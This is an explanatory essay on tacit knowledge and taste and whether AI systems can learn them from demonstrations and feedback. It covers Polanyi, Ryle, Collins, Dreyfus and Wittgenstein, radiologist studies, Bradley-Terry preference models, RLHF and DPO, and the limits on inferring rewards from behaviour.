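# Tacit knowledge and how far AI systems can learn it from demonstrated taste and feedback

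## What tacit knowledge and taste are, and how a machine learns from people

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in actions or judgments but cannot fully put into words. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, and the standard examples are riding a bicycle and recognising a face. When experts cannot write down what they know, a machine has to learn it from their work, their choices or their corrections.

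Radiologists can sometimes tell that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is abnormal without being able to point to the abnormality. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment in which Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Some contained a subtle mass or distortion of a kind that radiologists often miss even with unlimited time. The radiologists told abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance, but novices did not. On the d′ scale, where 0 is guessing, the radiologists scored about 0.7 at the shortest exposure and about 1 at the longest. (A d′ of 1 means roughly that someone shown one normal and one abnormal mammogram will pick out the abnormal one three times in four.) When asked to click on the abnormality after a half-second look, the radiologists did no better than chance.

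In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms that had been passed as normal, from women who were later found to have cancer. Some of the mammograms had no visible sign of cancer, and the radiologists still did slightly better than chance on them. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*. Radiologists again beat chance, and also beat untrained observers, but the signal was weak and unlimited viewing time brought no consistent gain.

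*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* sets out two explanations of what radiologists pick up in a glimpse. They may detect a particular spot, which guides their eyes towards it, or they may detect something about the texture of the whole breast, with no spot to find. The results from images without visible cancer support the second explanation for at least part of the effect. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that computer measurements of the whole image can predict that impression. So a radiologist may be unable to say what made an image look suspicious, while someone else with the right instruments can partly identify it.

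### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi's slogan for tacit knowledge, from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, is "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). For example, people can recognise a face they know among a million others but usually cannot tell how they do it. The same article points out that the slogan is ambiguous, because "cannot tell" might mean "cannot tell all of it at once" or "can never tell".

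An earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), draws a more exact distinction between attending to a thing and relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on a pattern of small muscular acts. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on its features. People cannot put into words the things they merely rely on, and shifting attention to those things tends to spoil the performance, as when a batsman spoils his stroke by looking at his bat instead of the ball. Polanyi grants that researchers may one day find out how cyclists balance, but this would not refute his claim, since cyclists could ride before anyone found out.

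Polanyi also answers the objection that people must be able to convey skills, since they teach them. He argues that a teacher can only give instructions and point to instances, and the pupil has to work out what the instances have in common. A pupil who does so has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi writes that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. His account also fairly describes machine learning from examples, where the teacher supplies cases and the program has to work out the skill from them.

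Some years earlier, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) had drawn a related distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Adding a maxim about when to use the others would not help, because the opponent would have to know how to apply that one too. The same is true of every further maxim, so playing well must at some point depend on an ability that is not one more known fact.

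Ryle holds that we can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that even a complete explanation would not turn its reader into a chess player. Polanyi is concerned with experts who cannot write such an explanation in the first place.

Philosophers have reopened Ryle's argument in the last twenty years or so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys the replies. "Intellectualists", who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, point out that people can use what they know without stopping to consider it. Someone leaving a room can turn the knob and push without thinking of any proposition about doors. This blocks one version of the regress. Swimming is a harder case for them, because an instructor can point at a swimmer and truly say, "that is a way in which you could swim too", and the pupil can believe it without knowing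 how to swim. Intellectualists usually reply that a real swimmer grasps the same fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it presupposes know-how. One defender, Pavese, models the practical grasp on a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already execute. The dispute matters little here, because on either view a pupil can accept a true sentence about swimming and still be unable to swim.

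### Three reasons why knowledge stays unsaid

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, asks in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) what stops people from writing a given piece of knowledge down. He finds three answers and names a kind of tacit knowledge after each.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could put into words but has not. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says it is tacit "for no deep reason": people keep secrets, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. His usual example is the TEA laser, a new design that seven British laboratories were trying to build in the 1970s after American ones had succeeded. Collins visited six of them and found that no scientist got one working from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had also talked to people who had done it. One detail that mattered was the inductance of an electrical lead,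 which had to be short. Early builders copied existing designs, including the short lead, and so got it right without knowing why. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew about the lead, it is odd to call this knowledge at all. That seems right about the word, but the example still shows that copying can pass on a feature that neither party could have listed.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for this, in which the rider steers into a curve on the side towards which the bicycle is tipping, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. No person can ride by that formula, but Collins thinks a robot with much faster reactions might. He therefore thinks science can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, even though the rider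 can't. The radiologists' half-second impression is probably partly somatic.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and individuals draw on it by living in that group. Speaking a language is one example. Cycling through traffic is another, since it takes a sense of what other road users will do and tolerate. Stephen Henry, who works in clinical medicine, adds a small and telling one. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, reports a patient who was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one, a judgement that depends on what counts as kind in a doctor. Collins's own case is the master baker: a machine can take over a great deal of the work, but not the decision about how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He does not see how anyone could make this kind explicit by steps from what is known now. (Whether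 a machine could acquire it anyway is in dispute.)

The three usually occur together, and Collins remarks that they feel the same to the person who lacks them. A record of an expert's decisions will also mix them, with no indication of which decisions the expert could have explained.

### Taste, liking and noise

Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse in a field that has no fixed test of quality. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a program either runs or crashes, but there is no such test for a short story, a joke or a research question. In Collins's classification, much of taste has to be collective tacit knowledge, because what counts as a good ending or a tired premise depends on what a community of readers has already read.

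Take a magazine editor who reads five hundred stories a year and accepts ten. Her verdict on any one story is roughly a sum:

verdict = shared taste + personal liking + noise

Shared taste is the part of an editor's judgment that other competent editors would agree with. Personal liking is consistent but particular to her, such as a fondness for stories about the sea. Noise is the part that would change from day to day, depending on things like whether she was tired or had just read something terrible.

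A single verdict doesn't show how much of it is noise, personal liking or shared judgement, so separating them takes repeated judgements. If an editor rereads a story months later, having forgotten it, her disagreement with herself is noise. If several editors each read it more than once, the consistent differences between them are personal liking, and whatever they still have in common is the shared part. "Shared" always means shared by some group, and poets and people who buy greetings cards will not agree about verse. Agreement also doesn't prove quality, because averaging over more judges cancels noise but not a bias they all share.

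This editor's liking for sea stories is not an error, either. A model that helps her sort her own pile should learn it, but a model that serves the public probably should not, since for that purpose her liking is much like noise.

### Four routes from a person to a model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which training adjusts to bring its outputs closer to some target. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text. They then train it further to behave as they want, a stage called post-training. Such a model could learn the editor's taste in four ways.

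The editor could write down her criteria. Her list might ask for fewer than five thousand words, an opening that raises a question and an ending that feels earned. Developers can put the list in the model's input, which is called prompting and does not change the model itself. They can write a program to check the word limit. Or they can have a second model grade drafts against the list and train the first model on the grades. All of these methods leave out whatever the editor forgot or could not put into words. Ryle's chess player is relevant here too, because "feels earned" is useless to a reader who cannot tell an earned ending from an unearned one. A language model may well apply the phrase sensibly, but then her list is pointing it to a taste it learned mostly from the millions of other texts in its training.

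She could instead provide stories that she admires or has written herself. This is teaching by demonstration, which for language models usually means fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples. The training program gives the model the beginning of a story and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. It then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word the writer used, moves on one word, and repeats this through the whole collection. Robot builders do something similar when they train a machine to reproduce a human operator's movements from camera images recorded at the time. Imitation is attractive because nobody needs to know what makes the work good. The laser builders could copy the short lead without knowing why it mattered, and a model can copy features of good writing in the same way. But it will copy verbal tics and the house style for dates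 just as faithfully. It also can't learn from the sentences the writer tried and cut, because the finished story doesn't contain them, although much of the writer's taste went into those cuts.

The third route is to show the editor two drafts written to the same request and ask her to pick the better one. She doesn't have to give reasons or a score, which suits a judge who relies on features she cannot name. It also avoids the problem that one person's seven out of ten is another's five. But each choice carries at most one bit of information, so developers need a great many of them, usually from many people. Corrections carry more information. When the editor rewrites a paragraph, her version is a demonstration, and it also provides a comparison in which her version is preferred to the original.

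Developers could instead use decisions she has already made. Her twenty years of acceptances and rejections are recorded judgements, as are readers' votes and scientists' citations. Such records are plentiful and cheap to collect, and people did not make them for a study. But nobody designed them to measure quality. She may have accepted a story because its author was famous, or because the spring issue was four pages short. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar items, such as two answers to the same question posted within the same hour, but they cannot remove every other influence on a vote.

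### From choices to a trained model

Comparisons and many recorded judgements can be written as a list of pairs in which one item beat another. A little mathematics turns that list into something a model can learn from.

Suppose a hundred raters compare drafts A and B, and 73 choose A. How much better is A? The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which bears the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assigns each item a score r and links the scores to the choices:

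P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. The natural logarithm of the odds gives the difference between the scores. For the 73%, ln(0.73/0.27) is 0.99, so the fitted scores differ by about 1. For a 90 to 10 split, they would differ by 2.2. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 5 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

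The model also makes predictions about pairs that no one has compared. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that about 88% of raters will prefer A to C. If raters split evenly instead, no set of scores fits all three results.

The same score difference can come from quite different situations, though. All hundred raters might share a slight preference for A but choose inconsistently, or 73 might love A and 27 love B, with each rater certain to choose the same way again. The fitted difference is about 1 in both cases.

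Bradley-Terry scores cover only the items that raters have compared, so to score new text, developers train a reward model, which learns from preference signals to score outputs as the raters would. They usually start from a language model and alter it so that it reads a request and a response and returns a single number. For each pair in the data, the training program computes both numbers, puts them through the formula above, and adjusts the model to make the rater's actual choice more probable. If the chosen draft gets 2 and the rejected one gets 1, the rater's choice has a probability of 0.73, and the penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the penalty would be 1.31 and the adjustment would be bigger. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score a story that no rater has read, though the score may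 not be reliable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the language model. For each of many requests, the language model writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high scorers more likely and responses like the low scorers less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything the raters judged. In the basic procedure, no human reads the responses during this loop, so training relies on the reward model's scores even when they are wrong.

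Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For each pair, it makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces r with a measure of how much more likely the trained model is than the starting model to write the response. The method is simpler to run, but in its basic form it learns only from pairs that someone has already collected, whereas a reward model can score new responses as the language model produces them.

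All of these procedures will run on any set of choices, including ones the raters made by tossing coins. So a training run that finishes without trouble is no evidence that a model has acquired anybody's taste. Finding that evidence means answering four other questions. Is there a stable taste to learn, one that holds from one day to the next and from one expert to another? If there is, are the examples and choices enough to identify it, or would several different tastes have produced the same ones? Does the taste survive training that rewards the model for scoring as highly as it can? And does it extend to new work, such as a kind of story nobody had written when the editor made her choices?

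## Philosophical arguments over whether machines can acquire tacit knowledge

Philosophers were arguing about whether a machine could have an expert's skill long before anyone could train one on an expert's choices. They first criticized programs made of written rules, the main kind of artificial intelligence for decades. Some of their arguments apply only to such programs, but others, if sound, apply equally to a language model trained on millions of books.

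### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on Martin Heidegger, made the best-known early case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). It goes roughly like this:

1. A skilled person sees what matters in a situation and responds to it, without working through rules.
2. Rules can't do this job, because something has to pick out which facts are relevant to each rule, and a further rule about relevance has the same problem.
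3. People manage because they have bodies and needs, so some things in a situation already matter to them.
4. A computer has no body and no situation, only facts and rules.

Dreyfus concluded that computers could not have human skill.

Chess was an early test. Collins (2024) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that Dreyfus thought grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while a program has to search a tree of moves and replies that soon grows too large for any computer. Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster. In fact, a program only had to search a little further ahead and estimate which player stood better, which Collins says surprised everyone. Dreyfus may well have been right about how grandmasters see the board, but a machine could match their results by another method.

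Lowney (2026) reports in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus also thought computers could never drive cars, because nobody could lay out the skill as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Their engineers trained the software to recognise pedestrians from examples instead of writing down how to do it, so Dreyfus was wrong to think a machine would need explicit instructions, even though he was right that nobody could provide them.

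The economist David Autor made a similar argument about jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). To automate a task, a programmer has to state the procedure. People cannot do this for many tasks they perform, such as writing a persuasive paragraph, so those tasks should resist automation. Autor called this barrier Polanyi's paradox. He knew that machine learning might offer a way round it, but reported the suspicion that learning systems would be right on average and miss the important exceptions.

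In an essay for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes how AI got around people's inability to put their tacit knowledge into words. Babies recognise faces and voices long before they can reason about anything difficult. AI developed in nearly the reverse order, with expert systems and chess programs arriving well before competent perception. Machine perception improved once the internet had supplied enormous numbers of labelled pictures and recordings, because learning systems could look for patterns in them that people couldn't describe.

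Kambhampati thinks the field then went too far by insisting on learning from data even where people have good explicit knowledge. He calls this "Polanyi's revenge". One group taught a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He has also heard of companies that turn their standard procedures into training data so that a model can learn the procedures back. He compares this to a new employee who refuses all advice on how the company works and insists on finding out by watching. Learning this way is slow and can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For example, marks that surgeons had drawn on the skin beside harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma.

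Defenders of learning systems usually argue that human brains are also neural networks and eventually developed explicit knowledge, so these systems may too. Kambhampati, writing before ChatGPT, answered "perhaps", but said they were still far from it. Language models have since closed part of the gap, because people can give them written instructions. His warning still applies to the training of taste. Suppose a magazine editor never accepts stories over five thousand words. A model that learns only from her verdicts has to infer the limit, and may instead learn to dislike some feature that long stories tend to have, such as a large cast. It is better for her to state the criteria she can. It would be evidence against his view if a learner given only verdicts proved as reliable and as easy to correct as one also given the stated rules, with the same amount of data.

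Dreyfus maintained his objection after neural networks arrived, but in a form that no longer depended on rules. In the introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he pointed out that there are many ways to generalise from any set of examples. He argued that a network would need something like human needs and emotions and a human body to generalise as people do.

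Collins, himself a critic of AI, gives what may be the best reply. He holds that "language contains practice", meaning that someone who spends long enough talking with members of a group can become fluent in its judgements without ever doing the work. He calls this interactional expertise and has tested it with "Imitation Games", in which people from one group try to pass as members of another under questioning. If Collins is right, much of what the body contributes to judgement is expressed in talk, and a system could learn it there. The argument does not cover physical skills such as riding a bicycle. It would count against Dreyfus if a system without a body judged unfamiliar cases as experts do, and for him if its errors clustered around pain, effort or touch and persisted however much more text it learned from.

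### Rules and the people who share them

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines a pupil learning to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he says he is continuing in the same way. All the examples he has seen are consistent with "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could interpret the explanation in an unexpected way too. Ryle's chess player had trouble choosing among many maxims, whereas Wittgenstein's pupil has a single rule, and even that doesn't determine how he should apply it. Wittgenstein answers that following a rule is a custom, and that there is a right way to continue the series because people continue it that way.

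Collins builds his argument about machines on this. In outline:

1. No rule, and no finite set of examples, fixes what counts as applying it correctly in a new case.
2. What counts as correct depends on the practice of a social group, and the practice keeps changing.
3. People keep up with it by being members of the group, chiefly by talking with the others.
4. Machines are not members.

So machines lack collective tacit knowledge, his name for the kind that belongs to a group.

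In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and Kusch distinguished two types of action. People do "mimeomorphic" actions, such as a golf swing or a salute, the same way each time, or at least try to. In a "polimorphic" action, such as writing a love letter, the right behaviour depends on the social context, so sending the same letter to three people is not performing the same action three times. A machine can reproduce a mimeomorphic action by copying the movements, but to reproduce a polimorphic action it would have to know how the behaviour should change with the context.

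Most real work mixes the two. On his blog DevelopSense, the software tester Michael Bolton gives the example of driving. Changing gear is mimeomorphic, and most North American drivers leave it to the car. Merging into traffic is polimorphic, since it depends on what other drivers expect, and that differs from country to country. Drawing on Collins, Bolton adds that people in China and India calmly put up with driving that a Westerner would consider suicidal. But an outsider can easily get a group's standards wrong, as a Chinese driver suggested when he replied under the post that he was upset all the time.

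Collins says in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, as quoted by Bolton, that polimorphic actions remain "outside the domain of the explicable" for the foreseeable future. But a system may still be able to learn a task that nobody can explain. A language model can write a love letter that changes with what the user says about the recipient, without having been given rules for doing so. Collins largely accepts this point. In his 2024 article, he says that older AI replaced socialisation with mechanical rule-following, while neural networks undergo "something much closer to human socialisation". He still objects that a language model never had a childhood in a family, where people pick up their moral sense, and that its developers have to correct its behaviour afterwards. He calls this correction retrospective socialisation, and training on human feedback is one way of doing it.

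Collins and Thorne (2026) object, in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, that scientists acquire expert taste by talking in small, closed groups, while language models learn from what people have written down. In their example of such taste, Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it professionally done, but the group chose not to follow it up, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and something about the style was off. Scientists discuss new ideas well before they write much about them, so language models should be weakest on the newest science.

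This is plausible, but several of the physicists' reasons were in print, including the author's thin record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria by reading, but they argue that physicists would not trust a statistical measure of what is normal, because it would also screen out a real breakthrough. They also imagine placing a model among physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins did for 45 years. They say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacks.

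Collins and Thorne's experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching. Later versions got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or to corrections by the developers. In April 2025 they therefore tried a new version, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked recommended switching. They also asked 14 people, but discarded four responses, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The remaining ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

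The gap is large even if all four excluded participants count as failures. But the researchers had just explained the original puzzle to the participants, who may have been looking for a twist, and the models dated from early 2025. A bigger problem is that Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass once people have discussed their paper, and would explain that success the same way they explained the glass doors. Neither failure nor success on a published puzzle could then count against their explanation. Collins also tried a variant in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how. If nobody had written about a variant like this before, their explanation doesn't easily account for the result.

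A cleaner test would use many new variants, kept off the internet and shown to each model once. An equivalent test for taste would measure whether a model agrees with a group's members about new kinds of work as often as they agree with one another. If it did so without access to any of their conversations, the result would seriously weaken Collins's argument. He and Kusch could still argue, as they do in their book, that machines only mimic actions and never act. No observation of a machine's output could refute that claim. But mimicry would be enough for someone who wants to know how much of an editor's taste a model can learn, provided it remained accurate on stories the model had never seen.

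### Knowledge in the structure of a model

A system can give the right answers because it has memorised them, or because one internal mechanism handles all the related cases. The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) proposed a technical sense of "tacit knowledge" that distinguishes the two. On his account, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule is not stated in the system but describes a structure that causes its behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in this sense.

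Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs that share a meaning must lead to their outputs through a common cause. For example, if a network answers "Paris" to many different questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, one mechanism should be responsible for all those answers. And the inputs must share some property that triggers this mechanism. Davies thought that typical neural networks failed the last condition. In such a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns have no identical feature that could trigger the same mechanism.

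Budding replies that the feature need not be identical. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough for a model to process the words in similar ways. This makes the condition much easier to meet, since almost any useful network will treat similar inputs somewhat alike. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether there is a common cause.

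Her evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted its internal activity until it could no longer recall a fact, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought the fact back. They then edited the numbers in one of those places so that the model gave Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Edits like this also changed the model's answers to paraphrased prompts, and mostly left other facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit would have changed its answer to only one sentence.

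Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Edits sometimes failed to carry over, or altered unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the places identified by tracing, so the method may not locate the common cause even if there is one. If edits generally changed only the exact sentence they targeted, her claim would fail.

The Eiffel Tower example also differs from Polanyi's cases, because anyone can say where the tower is. The knowledge is tacit only in that an engineer can't read it off the model's numbers, whereas Polanyi's experts could not put what they knew into words. To extend the argument to taste, someone would have to find a structure in a model that affects its verdicts on, say, every unearned ending, and show that altering it changes those verdicts together without changing the others. Even then, the structure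 might embody the wrong taste, because Budding's question is only whether a model contains a general rule. Whether that rule is the editor's depends on how well the model's verdicts match hers.

### Human judgement as a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton worry more that machines will get stuck at the level of human judgement than that they will fall short of it. People usually reward a system for outputs that look good to them, before anyone has seen the results. If a strategy is better than the judges realise, they will mark it down and the system will not learn it. Silver and Sutton conclude that such training limits performance, and that systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, such as whether a student passes an exam.

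AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go developed at DeepMind under David Silver, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. Good Go players often cannot say why a move is right, so this was a reasonable case of learning tacit skill from demonstration. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human expert would have about a one in ten thousand chance of playing. Some commentators first took the move for a mistake, so a system trained to please them would probably have learned to avoid it.

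The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with the rules and random play, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves but played worse. AlphaZero then applied much the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and beat a leading program in each.

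All these games have a fixed rule for who has won, and Collins also limits the triumph of self-play to games "with exhaustively defined rules". A program can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules determine each result. If it wrote a million short stories, it could find out which ones were good only if something judged them. Even in Go, self-play gave AlphaGo Zero a different and stronger skill rather than the taste of human players, and professionals then had to study that skill.

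Human judgement also sets a less definite limit on AI systems than Silver and Sutton suggest. People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so a system that learns from an editor's choices may come to write better than the editor, and perhaps even judge better. If it learns from many editors, much of the inconsistency and personal preference in their choices will average out, but any bias they share will remain. A system trained only on human approval would be evidence against Silver and Sutton's argument if it regularly found strategies that its judges had undervalued but that later succeeded on a test those judges accepted.

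It is hard to say how a joke could be tested except by human approval. If nobody ever laughs at it, nothing else seems able to make it good. Silver and Sutton answer that people can be part of the environment from which a system learns. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe is only predicting one. On this view, a comedy writer who judges a script is predicting a consequence, which is the audience's laughter.

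The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whose approval counts, or when. A reader's rating a minute after finishing a story and her urge to reread it ten years later are both consequences of the story, yet they may favour different stories. The later response is probably closer to what people mean by quality, but developers can't wait ten years for it. Similarly, it can take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, and supervisors have to rely on judgement in the meantime. A system that learns taste in such fields will have to learn much of it from people's predictions of these later results.

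Argument alone can't settle how low a ceiling that imposes, how often a model trained on real verdicts will go wrong like Wittgenstein's pupil, or whether experts agree about new cases well enough for there to be one right way to go on. But the pupil's problem can be stated exactly, as the question of how many different tastes would have produced the same choices.

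## What mathematics says about inferring a taste from choices and demonstrations

To ask exactly how many tastes fit the same choices, researchers represent what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to every action she might take in every situation she might face. A policy specifies what she actually does in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy, or an editor's taste from her decisions.

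Most theorems about inferring a taste from choices and demonstrations assume a model of how people behave, such as the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody has proved that people choose as that model assumes, and at best they do so approximately. A theorem can therefore be correct and still not apply to any actual editor.

### Different wants, same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out every reward function for which a given policy is the best possible one. Many reward functions fit, even though they assumed that the expert makes no mistakes. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good.

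In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask which differences between reward functions remain hidden even after unlimited data. They group together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, since no amount of that data can distinguish between them. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group would lead to the same result in use.

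Some differences are always harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change what it is best to do. Less obviously, take a chess player who cares only about the result and another who also enjoys being ahead on material. The second player gains a point of pleasure for each pawn's worth she wins, loses a point for each pawn's worth she gives up, and has to hand back whatever she has left when the game ends. Over a whole game the extra points add up to zero, so the two players should make the same moves. The general version, called potential shaping, is

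new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

where Φ is any score for situations that is zero at the end, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Over a whole game the Φ terms cancel, except the one for the starting position, which the player can't affect.

Other differences are harmless only while circumstances stay the same. Suppose an editor has to choose between a safe story, worth 5 to her, and an experimental one, which succeeds half the time. If a success is worth 10 to her and a failure −6, the experimental story is worth 2 on average. If a success is worth 4 and a failure 0, the average is still 2. She prints the safe story in both cases, so her record at this magazine fits both sets of values. But if she moves to a magazine where four in five experimental stories succeed, an experimental story is worth 6.8 on average under the first set of values and 3.2 under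 the second, so she should print it only if she holds the first.

Watching the editor at both magazines could resolve the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments are enough, assuming the expert chooses partly at random but favours actions with better long-run results. Under the same assumption, demonstrations in one environment under two discount factors are also enough, which is like watching the editor once when she is in a hurry and once when she can wait. Both results require her reward function to stay the same throughout, and an editor's taste may well change when she changes jobs.

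### Playing badly or trying to lose

All of this assumes that the expert is good at getting what she wants, or at least errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. Imagine a chess player who loses quickly. Here are four explanations:

- She wants to win and plays badly.
- She wants to lose and is good at it.
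- She has no preference at all and moves out of habit.
- She wants to make exactly these moves, for their own sake, and plays perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all her skill and biases. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. So even someone who knew what the player would do in every possible position could not rule out any account of what she wants. Watching her in other tournaments wouldn't help either, whereas watching the editor at a second magazine would.

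Scientists usually deal with this kind of thing by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation:

1. Any explanation of the player has to generate her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. "She wants to make exactly these moves" is just the policy plus a few words, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.
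3. "She wants to win, but overlooks knight forks and tires after an hour" contains more than the policy does, so it is longer.
4. Any explanation can be turned upside down by putting a minus sign on what she wants and another on how she pursues it, which adds almost nothing to its length.

This part is less secure than the first theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal. But it is hard to see why a natural measure of simplicity would favour "wants to win" over its mirror image.

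This matters to a coach, who has to know which moves were mistakes, but not to a program that only has to predict the player's next move. Similarly, suppose an editor accepts more stories by famous authors than the stories' quality explains. She may want famous names in the magazine, or fame may cloud her judgement. A model has to distinguish these explanations if it is supposed to judge as she would on her best day, but not if it only has to imitate her.

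The usual reply is that modest assumptions restore much of the inference. One such assumption is that the player makes worse mistakes less often. In the standard version, called Boltzmann or noisy rationality, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β measures how careful she is. If she picks a sound move over a blunder nine times in ten and β is 1, the sound move's value to her is ln(9), or about 2.2, higher than the blunder's. An observer who wrongly puts β at 1.1 gets 2.0, which is about a tenth too low, but still concludes that she is trying to win.

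Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They also constructed small biases that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but these were adversarial, chosen to do as much damage as possible.

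Systematic mistakes are more worrying than a slightly wrong β. If the player never sees knight forks, an observer who assumes random slips will conclude that she likes losing pieces to knights. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a person's irrationality sometimes made the inference easier, provided the observer knew what kind it was. This is because a perfect player takes the queen whether she values it at 9 or at 900, whereas someone who slips less when more is at stake reveals how much she cares. But when the observer assumed noisy rationality and the person was irrational in some other way, that wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a poor reward nearby because she couldn't see a better one further off, and the observer took this as evidence that the two were worth nearly the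 same.

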